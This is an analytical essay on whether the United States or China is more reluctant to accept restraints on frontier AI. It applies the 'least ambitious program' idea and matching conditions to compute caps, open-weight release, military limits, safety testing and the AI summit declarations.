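# The United States and China on Frontier AI Restraint: Which Is More Reluctant, and on What

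## The least ambitious party and the five kinds of restraint

American and Chinese companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, and neither government wants to hold its own companies back while the other's carry on. A restraint here means a limit that a state accepts on building, releasing or using AI, whether by its own agencies or by firms under its jurisdiction. A matching condition is a promise to restrain AI only as far as a named rival does. If both governments made that promise, the more reluctant one, called the least ambitious party, would set the result for both. Which government that is may depend on the restraint. A state willing to have both sides bound to test their models before release may refuse to limit the size of those models or how its armed forces use them.

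The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave this idea its standard form in 1980, and scholars of international agreements call it the law of the least ambitious program. Underdal held that when a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties consider it only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable ...". This is because, as Hovi and Sprinz (2006) explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, a unanimity rule gives the most reluctant party the final say.

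Underdal later narrowed the claim, arguing that only a party the others cannot do without has a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. But when two rivals make promises that refer specifically to each other, the bargain needs both of them. A state's acceptance level is the most restraint it would take on if the other did the same. The floor, meaning the level of restraint that matching leaves in force, is then the lower of the two states' acceptance levels. Hovi and Sprinz take "ambitious" to mean seeking more cooperation, for instance stricter rules, and not simply a bigger change from the present. By this definition, a government that wants to abolish existing rules is the less ambitious party, even though it is proposing a large change.

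### What the two governments might restrain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is about 24 times as much, but it labels that estimate speculative.

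A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute or on the hardware that developers train with. The same cap can restrict one country's developers long before it restricts the other's. By Epoch's estimates, a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, enforced in both countries in 2025, would have stopped Grok 3 and Grok 4. It would have allowed OpenAI's GPT-5, at roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, at 4 × 10²⁴.

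The second kind of restraint is a limit on releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. A limit on open release would let Moonshot keep selling access through its own servers but forbid it from publishing the weights. The argument for this limit is that nobody can recall weights once they are published. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking skill of open models.

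Military limits restrict what armed forces may hand over to a machine. Proposals from American and Chinese security experts include required human control over consequential cyberattacks, red lines around nuclear systems, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). These experts' proposals don't show how much either government would accept.

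Kimi K3 also provides an example of safety testing. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The two institutes published their results on July 23, a week after K3 became available to the public and a few days before the planned release of its weights. A pre-release testing rule would require developers to run tests like this one before the public could use a model, and a stricter version would forbid the release of a model that failed.

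The last kind of restraint is accepting institutions centred on the United Nations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. A government gives up little by backing such a panel, because the panel cannot forbid anything. A UN body with power to inspect laboratories would be a much more ambitious program, and a government's support for the panel is weak evidence that it would support inspections.

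### Who decides in Washington and Beijing

American AI policy comes mostly from the president, who acts through executive orders and the departments and can change policy quickly. Only Congress can write a lasting limit into federal statute, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Commerce Department administers the export controls on advanced chips and houses CAISI, while the Pentagon writes the rules for military systems. The president can override the departments' policies. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but The Straits Times reports that President Donald Trump decided in late 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the most advanced one.

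In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into national plans and regulations. The Cyberspace Administration, which answers to both the Party and the state, is the main regulator of algorithms, training data and the labels required on AI-generated content. The foreign ministry presents China's proposals abroad and responds to criticism. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slowdown in AI and further limits on Chinese development, the ministry dismissed the warnings about China as "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). But the ministry does not command the armed forces, which answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, so a diplomat's statement about military AI is less binding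 than one about the UN.

Officials who mainly handle other issues sometimes negotiate on AI. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who usually deals with Washington on trade. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the talks aimed to avoid shared risks.

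Any description of "the American position" also needs a date, because the position can change with the administration. Joe Biden handed the White House to Trump on January 20, 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. A statement from 2023 or 2024 is therefore evidence of what Biden's administration would have accepted, but weak evidence of what Trump's would. China has had no such break, because Xi has led the Party since 2012, though its policy can still change. Signals from a single American administration can also seem contradictory. On September 14, 2026, Trump brushed aside new federal rules and called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax". Six days later, Bessent announced the notification proposal. These positions are reasonably consistent if Trump's government opposes rules on American companies but still wants a way to reach Beijing in an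 emergency, which is another reason to consider the issues separately.

### Two industries and the gap between them

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the United States as having three frontier champions and China as having a changing group of dozens. The leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) mostly keep their model weights private and sell access. The leading Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, mostly publish theirs. Both sides have exceptions. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba kept its large Qwen3-Max closed a month later. Open release has won Chinese firms many users. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes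 requests to many developers' models.

Chinese developers also work with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a sixteenth of its rough figure for GPT-5. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the view of Bloomberg Intelligence analysts that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese firms look for efficiency and may give up some performance to get it. This is surely a matter of necessity as well as choice, given the export controls and the size of the sites available. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in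 Tennessee.

Sources disagree on how far Chinese models trail American ones, with estimates from 2026 ranging from about two months to about nine. The longest record is Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every top-scoring model on the index was American, and Chinese models matched those scores seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, which CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats as broadly consistent with the usual figure of seven.

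Later estimates are mostly shorter. UK AISI has put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that put the lag for Chinese open-weight models at four months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though this compares types of release, not countries. The lowest figure comes from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who told China Daily, a state newspaper, that the gap had shrunk to "about two to three months".

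Percentages make the race look closer still. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford University's AI Index, using a different measure, had already found a difference of only 2.7% in March. The estimates in months could still be right, because a few percent can represent a good deal of further work when the best models all score near the top of a test, and an average over many tests can hide a large difference on the hard ones. On 41 tasks that required working attacks on a piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models managed it on 20 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They also had to judge K3's overall hacking ability from this one benchmark, so their estimate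 for K3 has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

The answer also depends on when the gap is measured. Park (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* in South Korea's Electronic Times, reported that on October 26, 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's list, three points behind the best American model. American developers then released new models, and by mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on copying. Four to eight months seems the most defensible estimate for late 2026, since the estimates from the two governments' testing institutes and Epoch all fall within that range. The range covers only released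 models, and CFR's analysis suggests that the true gap may be widening because American firms use their own AI to speed up work on the next generation.

For a matching condition, the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down may be a better measure than today's lag. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, an essay tilmanr and Schaeffer published on December 1, 2026, argues that this remaining gap is what matters. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, through such means as smuggled chips or distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Washington accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation in September 2026, and Beijing denies the charge. If the American-derived part is large, a slowdown in the United States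 would slow Chinese developers too, and American companies could accept considerable restraint and still keep their lead. If it is small, Chinese developers would catch up within months unless Beijing accepted the same limit, and an American government that believed this would have a strong reason to insist on matching.

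## How a matching condition turns two positions into a floor

A government that insists on matching makes a promise of the form "we will go as far as you do, up to a certain point". That point is the state's acceptance level. Write a(i,k) for the acceptance level of state i on issue k. The floor on that issue is then

f(k) = min over i of a(i,k),

where min means the lower of the two values. If one state would accept level 3 on some scale and the other level 5, matching leaves level 3 in force for both.

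The formula follows from the wording of the promises. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) covers the general case for climate policy. Each country states the least it will do for every level of effort by the others, and the mechanism binds all of them to the largest set of actions that fits every statement. When two states promise only to match each other, neither has to do more than the other, so both do the same amount. Neither has to go beyond its own acceptance level, so the largest amount the mechanism can bind them to is the lower of the two levels.

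Both states also keep their word if neither restrains anything, because each promised only to do as much as the other. Heitzig and colleagues avoid this outcome with their rule that the largest amount applies. Two governments that only announce a willingness to match have no such rule, so each can wait indefinitely for the other. The formula therefore gives the level that matching can reach, but the two governments still need a way to get there, such as an agreed starting date.

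### Acting alone and acting together

An acceptance level is a conditional position. It can be much higher than a state's unconditional position, which is what it will do whatever its rival does. Heitzig and colleagues give an example with two identical countries, each of which pays for its own emission cuts while both benefit from them. With the numbers they choose, a country acting alone cuts its emissions by 30%, because further cuts would cost it more than it gains. If the other country must always cut by the same amount, each cut brings twice the benefit, and the best level for both rises to 60%. Judging either country by the 30% alone would therefore badly underestimate what it was willing to do.

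The same difference appears when each state can only restrain or race. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one state in three standard games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rival's rankings are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival restrains | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 2 |
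| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It restrains while the rival races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock, a state will race if its rival does, so an observer who sees two states racing can't tell which game they are in. A state's acceptance level depends instead on whether it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each state prefers mutual restraint and would accept a matched limit. In deadlock, each prefers the mutual race, so its acceptance level is zero.

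A common objection to restraint addresses only a unilateral US pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work). The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but it does not show whether Washington would accept a pause that also stopped Alibaba.

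A matching promise also serves a different purpose in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would do best by racing while its rival holds back, so both have a reason to break their word. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper, notes that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma and an unconditional one is not. An unconditional promise to restrain gives the rival the outcome it most wants, while a binding conditional one leaves only two possibilities, both restraining or both racing. In the assurance game, each state prefers to restrain if its rival does, and the obstacle is doubt about what the rival will do.

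*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous for everyone in it. It also argues that when a state's survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs. If both claims are right, matching could work for superintelligence, but it would not resolve a true prisoner's dilemma over survival. The second claim seems to matter less for modest restraints such as safety testing, where neither side's survival would depend on the other keeping its word.

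Players in a deadlock can come to prefer mutual safety if they start to see the race as riskier. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player earns 2 points a round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 point if both develop it safely. Taken one round at a time, this is a deadlock, but unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, each player can expect 59 points if both are safe, or 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both are unsafe. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. Similarly, a government's acceptance level could rise from zero without any change in its aims if it came to believe the danger was greater.

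Roussel and colleagues model this for a leading and a trailing state, each of which either pauses work on superintelligence or races towards it. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. For each state, they calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be, compared with the value of winning safely, to make pausing the better choice, both when the rival pauses and when it races. If each state would pause only if the other did, the result is an assurance game. Both race if they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, which is most likely when the two are nearly level. In some cases, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state races to catch up.

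These thresholds depend on assumed values and can't show what Washington or Beijing believes. The threshold that applies when a rival pauses is also a stricter test than an acceptance level, because a state passes it only if it would keep pausing even when it could race ahead. A binding matching condition removes that option, so two states in a prisoner's dilemma can both fail the test and still both want the bargain.

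### Three ways to write the condition

Take two unnamed states, A and B, and three issues, with higher numbers meaning more restraint. A would accept (2, 6, 4) and B would accept (5, 1, 4).

Under the most natural wording, each state promises to do as much on each issue as the other does on that issue. The floors are then (2, 1, 4). A is the laggard on issue 1, B is the laggard on issue 2, and neither holds the other back on issue 3. Asking which state is the least ambitious party overall makes no sense here.

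The two governments could instead tie everything to the weakest restraint that either of them accepts on any issue. The lowest number in either list is B's 1 on issue 2, so the result is (1, 1, 1). Because B dislikes one restraint, both states lose the level of 4 that they would have accepted on issue 3. Adding more issues can lower this minimum but never raise it. Governments rarely propose such a condition openly, but a government that refuses safety testing because its rival rejects military limits is in effect applying it.

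Matching only the totals has a different weakness. A's levels add up to 12 and B's to 10, so each state has to reach 10. A can do this with (0, 6, 4) and B with (5, 1, 4). Both have then kept their promise, but A does nothing on issue 1, where B restrains itself, and B does far less than A on issue 2.

| Wording | What A does | What B does | Level both observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue by issue | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 4) |
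| Weakest element anywhere | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Totals only | (0, 6, 4), for example | (5, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |

The totals wording produces the most combined restraint from the two states, but A may not accept it. A would accept level 6 on issue 2 if B also went to 6, but its acceptance level doesn't show that it would stay at 6 while B did 1. If it wouldn't, the bargain may fail.

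The issue-by-issue floors never add up to more than the lower of the two totals. Here they add up to 7, against a lower total of 10. The two are equal only when one state is at least as reluctant as the other on every issue. That state is then the least ambitious party on every issue, so issue-by-issue matching leaves its whole position in force, with a separate level for each issue. A condition tied to the weakest element would still reduce those levels to one. Whether two rivals end up with one floor or several therefore depends on how they write the condition as well as on what each wants.

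### What the formula takes for granted

We can find the lower of two levels only if we can rank them. Hovi and Sprinz say that the law of the least ambitious program needs at least such a ranking, and they warn that it may be very hard to produce in practice, for instance when one program covers more issues and another sets stricter rules. The same problem arises within a single issue. The proposals on training compute reviewed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, set thresholds in numbers of operations but attach different consequences to them, so a lower number doesn't always mean more restraint. One draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge, reserves training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibits it completely above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

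If one state would accept mandatory audits from 10²³ operations upwards and the other would accept a ban above 10²⁵, neither position is clearly lower. It is probably best to divide the issue into parts, such as the threshold and what happens above it, and match each part separately.

Comparing levels across issues is harder still, and two of the three wordings require it. Those two need a common unit, while issue-by-issue matching needs only an order within each issue. Suppose we measure issue 2 in units a tenth of the size, so that A's 6 becomes 60 and B's 1 becomes 10. Nothing about the two states has changed, and B is still the laggard on issue 2. But the weakest element anywhere is now A's 2 on issue 1, so A appears to set the limit on every issue. The totals become 66 and 19, and issue 2 makes up most of each. There is no natural unit for comparing a compute cap with a vote for a UN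 panel, which is a strong reason to judge the two governments one issue at a time.

The formula also assumes that nothing happens without both states' consent. This is true by definition for two promises that depend on each other, although many international bodies decide by majority. Hovi and Sprinz point out, however, that if existing rules stay in place until everyone agrees to change them, the party that most wanted a rule can keep it in force. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had adopted them, any permanent member could prevent their removal. A matching promise doesn't protect the keener state in this way. When one state relaxes its restraint, the other's obligation falls too, so the reluctant state controls the floor after the deal as well as before.

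According to Hovi and Sprinz, Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments and political pressure can change a reluctant party's position, though he thought international decision-making still favours those who oppose new collective action. They describe how members of the European Union overcame British reluctance about a directive on large combustion plants by compensating Britain's former allies until it stood alone. This approach requires more than two parties, because it depends on winning over the reluctant party's allies.

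Underdal also assumed that each state cares only about its own gains, which he recognised as a simplification. That describes the United States and China poorly, since each wants to be ahead of the other. The formula still holds, because an acceptance level is what a state would accept, whatever its reasons. But rivalry may make these levels change with the gap between the two industries. The leading state might welcome a limit that preserves its lead, and the state behind might refuse the limit for the same reason.

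A state may also promise less than the most it would accept. In the climate example from Heitzig and colleagues, each country would like both to cut emissions by 60%, but by their formula it would still prefer matched cuts of anything up to 90% to no deal. A country that writes its own promise will stop at 60%, but it should agree to a take-it-or-leave-it demand for 80%. Hovi and Sprinz find that voting order can have a similar effect. If the weaker of two proposals comes up first, the more ambitious party can safely veto it, knowing that the reluctant party will prefer the stronger proposal to nothing. Published offers may therefore understate what governments would accept, and two governments may be able to reach a higher floor than their statements imply.

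### How real proposals word the condition

Some conditional promises depend on how dangerous AI has become rather than on what a rival does. After Trump's election victory in 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders "once we get too close to loss of control". Public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which take effect when an AI system shows a specified dangerous ability and which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended.

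Scholefield and colleagues added detail to the treaty in 2025. The institutes or other public bodies would audit models above a set compute threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure its development stopped. Developers would also face audits of their security and management, and cloud companies would have to report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the paper says it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

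The trigger in this treaty is a finding of danger. One attraction is that a state unwilling to stop anything today might still sign, because it would have to stop only if the danger became real. The state's acceptance level is low now but would be high in an emergency, and the treaty lets it commit to the higher level in advance.

The least ambitious party still matters, though, because both states have to sign and somebody has to find that a model is too dangerous. The more reluctant institute decides if the American and Chinese institutes must agree on that finding, while the more cautious one decides if a finding by either is enough. Scholefield and colleagues also report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, and would then have to accept each other's results. Each state would in practice be judging its own companies. At the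 time of the paper, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations performed similar functions between them.

Another approach gives every state the same rule. For climate policy, *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft) recommends a uniform carbon price, because each party then knows that it has to contribute only if all the others must follow the same rule. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those from 10²² upwards. With a single number, neither state has to wait for the other to move first. The logic of the floor still applies, since a state that finds the number too strict can refuse to sign.

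The proposal by Scher and colleagues is also a package, in which a state would have to accept restrictions on AI research, chip tracking and inspections of suspected sites along with the ban on large training runs. As with a condition tied to the weakest element, one intolerable item could lead a state to reject everything, unless the rest was valuable enough to make up for it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore sketch a route in stages, which begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. These stages would let the two governments adopt what they already agree on before settling the hardest issue.

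Once in force, the agreement would work very differently from a matching promise. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, could amend it only by consensus, so either state could block an amendment that weakened it. A state could still leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, a formula borrowed from arms control treaties. The withdrawing state would decide for itself whether events were extraordinary, and it might well cite a rival's cheating, so the clause allows a weak form of matching. But the state would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

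Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months, because builders have completed a frontier data center in about that time and a country outside the agreement might do the same. Finke also surveyed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found that they deal mainly with the departure of a single state, and that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke prefers a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Such a promise depends on time and safety progress, and a rival's conduct matters only through the right to withdraw.

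The mechanism designed by Heitzig and colleagues comes closest to true matching, and it needs no treaty. In their example, country A passes a law offering to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D then pass laws offering eight each if the world total reaches 30. The four offers add up to 34, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect. An American version for AI would need an act of Congress to bind the next president. A state with a comfortable lead could also promise two steps of restraint for each step by its rival, which could raise the result above the simple minimum.

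The evidence that such a mechanism would work is still thin. In a simple simulation, learning programs that used it did significantly better than programs that could not negotiate, but they did not reach the outcomes the theory predicts. Results from a fuller model of the climate and the economy were mixed. Heitzig and colleagues also observe that very few national climate pledges under the Paris Agreement contain conditions, and most of those are too vague to have much effect.

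One drawback they mention is that a country that already acts unconditionally has less left to offer in a bargain. A government that expects to negotiate therefore has a reason to hold back restraints it would otherwise adopt alone. Judged by its conduct, it will look more reluctant than it is until negotiations begin.

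## How official texts, votes and conduct reveal reluctance

We have to infer a government's acceptance level from its laws, budgets, votes, signatures, strategies and speeches, because the level describes what the government would do under a condition that its rival has mostly not met. Some of these acts require a government to give up much more than others do, and they are generally better evidence because governments have less reason to fake them.

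A restraint that a state already imposes on itself sets a lower bound on its acceptance level. If Washington made its developers test their models regardless of what China did, it would presumably accept China doing the same. Refusing a rival's genuine offer to match a restraint sets an upper bound. Racing while the rival races sets neither bound, because it happens in all three of the standard games.

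| Evidence, from most to least costly | What it costs the state | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Freedom of action for its own firms or agencies | The acceptance level is at least this high | How much further the state would go if its rival matched it |
| Budgets and procurement | Money, and the other uses for it | Which abilities the state wants | Whether it would give them up in a matched deal |
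| Recorded votes | Some standing with other governments | Its position on one exact text | Whether it would act on the text |
| Signatures | Very little, if the text is non-binding | It can live with the wording | Whether it would accept a binding version |
| Strategies | Some embarrassment if it changes course | Its priorities | Whether its agencies carried them out |
| Speeches | Almost nothing | The speaker's reasons | Whether the rest of the government agrees |

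An act of Congress is better evidence of willingness to restrain AI than an executive order, because it is harder to repeal. It also matters whom a law limits. American export controls on chips are binding and cost American companies sales, but they mainly limit developers in China, so they are weak evidence that Washington would restrain American developers.

Spending figures are easy to misread. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) put the four largest American AI companies' planned infrastructure spending at nearly $700 billion for the year. This is company money, so it shows what the government permits, not what it has chosen to buy. A defence ministry's contract for an autonomous weapon would be better evidence of what the state wants, but it wouldn't show whether the ministry would cancel the weapon if the rival cancelled its own.

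A recorded vote ties a government to an exact text, but when the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus, there are no individual votes to examine. Signing an AI declaration commits a government to even less. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes these commitments as soft law, meaning that they are not legally binding, and finds that states keep the decisive say over how to carry them out.

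However, the acts that take a government the most effort are not always the most relevant evidence. If a foreign minister publicly rejected a matched limit on training compute, that statement, though easy to make, would be better evidence of the acceptance level than a law on a related subject.

### The main strategy documents

Arguments about the two governments' positions often rely on four documents, none of which is a statute. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It had legal force as an instruction to federal agencies for less than 15 months, until Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, in an order that covered 78 orders and memoranda. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump objects to diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism"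 but gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation shows that the new administration rejected Biden's order as a whole, but not which parts it would have refused in a bargain with China.

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, under an executive order Trump signed that January. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in it. The plan's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), presents these actions as recommendations. The plan has no legal force of its own, so nothing changes until an agency acts. One recommendation is for the White House science office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI.

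Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on October 18, 2023, and China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General for reference five days later. The English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), introduces 11 paragraphs of proposals with "we would like to suggest" and sets no deadlines, penalties or duties for any named Chinese agency. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a demand directed more at Washington than at Beijing.

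The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on July 26, 2025, three days after the American plan. The World AI Conference and its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance formally issued it, and the foreign ministry posted the text, so it is a diplomatic document, not a Chinese regulation. A plan of July 17, 2026 on international AI cooperation has more standing in China because the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, issued it with other departments. But the measures listed in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), such as better access to data and computing power, would spread AI rather than limit it.

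Comparing these plans directly probably makes China look more willing to accept restraint than it is. The White House wrote the American plan to direct its own agencies in winning a race, while Beijing wrote the Chinese texts to tell other countries how everyone should behave. It would be fairer to compare the American plan with the State Council's domestic plans, and the Chinese initiative with American diplomatic statements.

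### The summit declarations as a test

Both governments had chances to endorse joint texts at the AI summits held between November 2023 and February 2026.

| Text | United States | China | What the participants undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | To study risks together and develop their own policies |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Yes | No, not invited to the session | To plan for cooperation on testing |
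| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Yes | No, not invited to the session | To cooperate on safety research |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No, though present | To work out thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | To widen access to AI and study its effects |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | To take note of voluntary initiatives |

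At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Its commitments were much milder. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their safety plans, and they accept that national approaches may differ. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, overstates the declaration by describing it as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. The participants affirmed only that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

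The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group at Bletchley, made up of the United States, nine other countries and the European Union, went further and recognised a growing role for governments in having models tested before and after release. China was not in this group. CSIS explains that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, at Bletchley and again in Seoul, so its absence from the leaders' texts is not evidence of reluctance.

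China's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement is harder to explain away. In the statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in France. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. China may have disliked the thresholds or resented its exclusion from the leaders' session, and the statement doesn't show which. Of all the summit texts, this one came closest to beginning a restraint, but the Paris Statement nine months later contained no thresholds.

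China signed the declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, sets out priorities such as access to AI and sustainability, and announces a platform for public-interest projects and a network of observatories on jobs. The British government complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address national security. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, urged countries not to sign because it found the text so vague. The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says that the American side reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance also warned the summit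 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain seems to have refused because the text was too weak, and the United States because it involved too much international governance.

A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. All the initiatives in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) are voluntary, and the participants mostly "take note" of them. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also warned countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, although the declaration his government endorsed fits that description.

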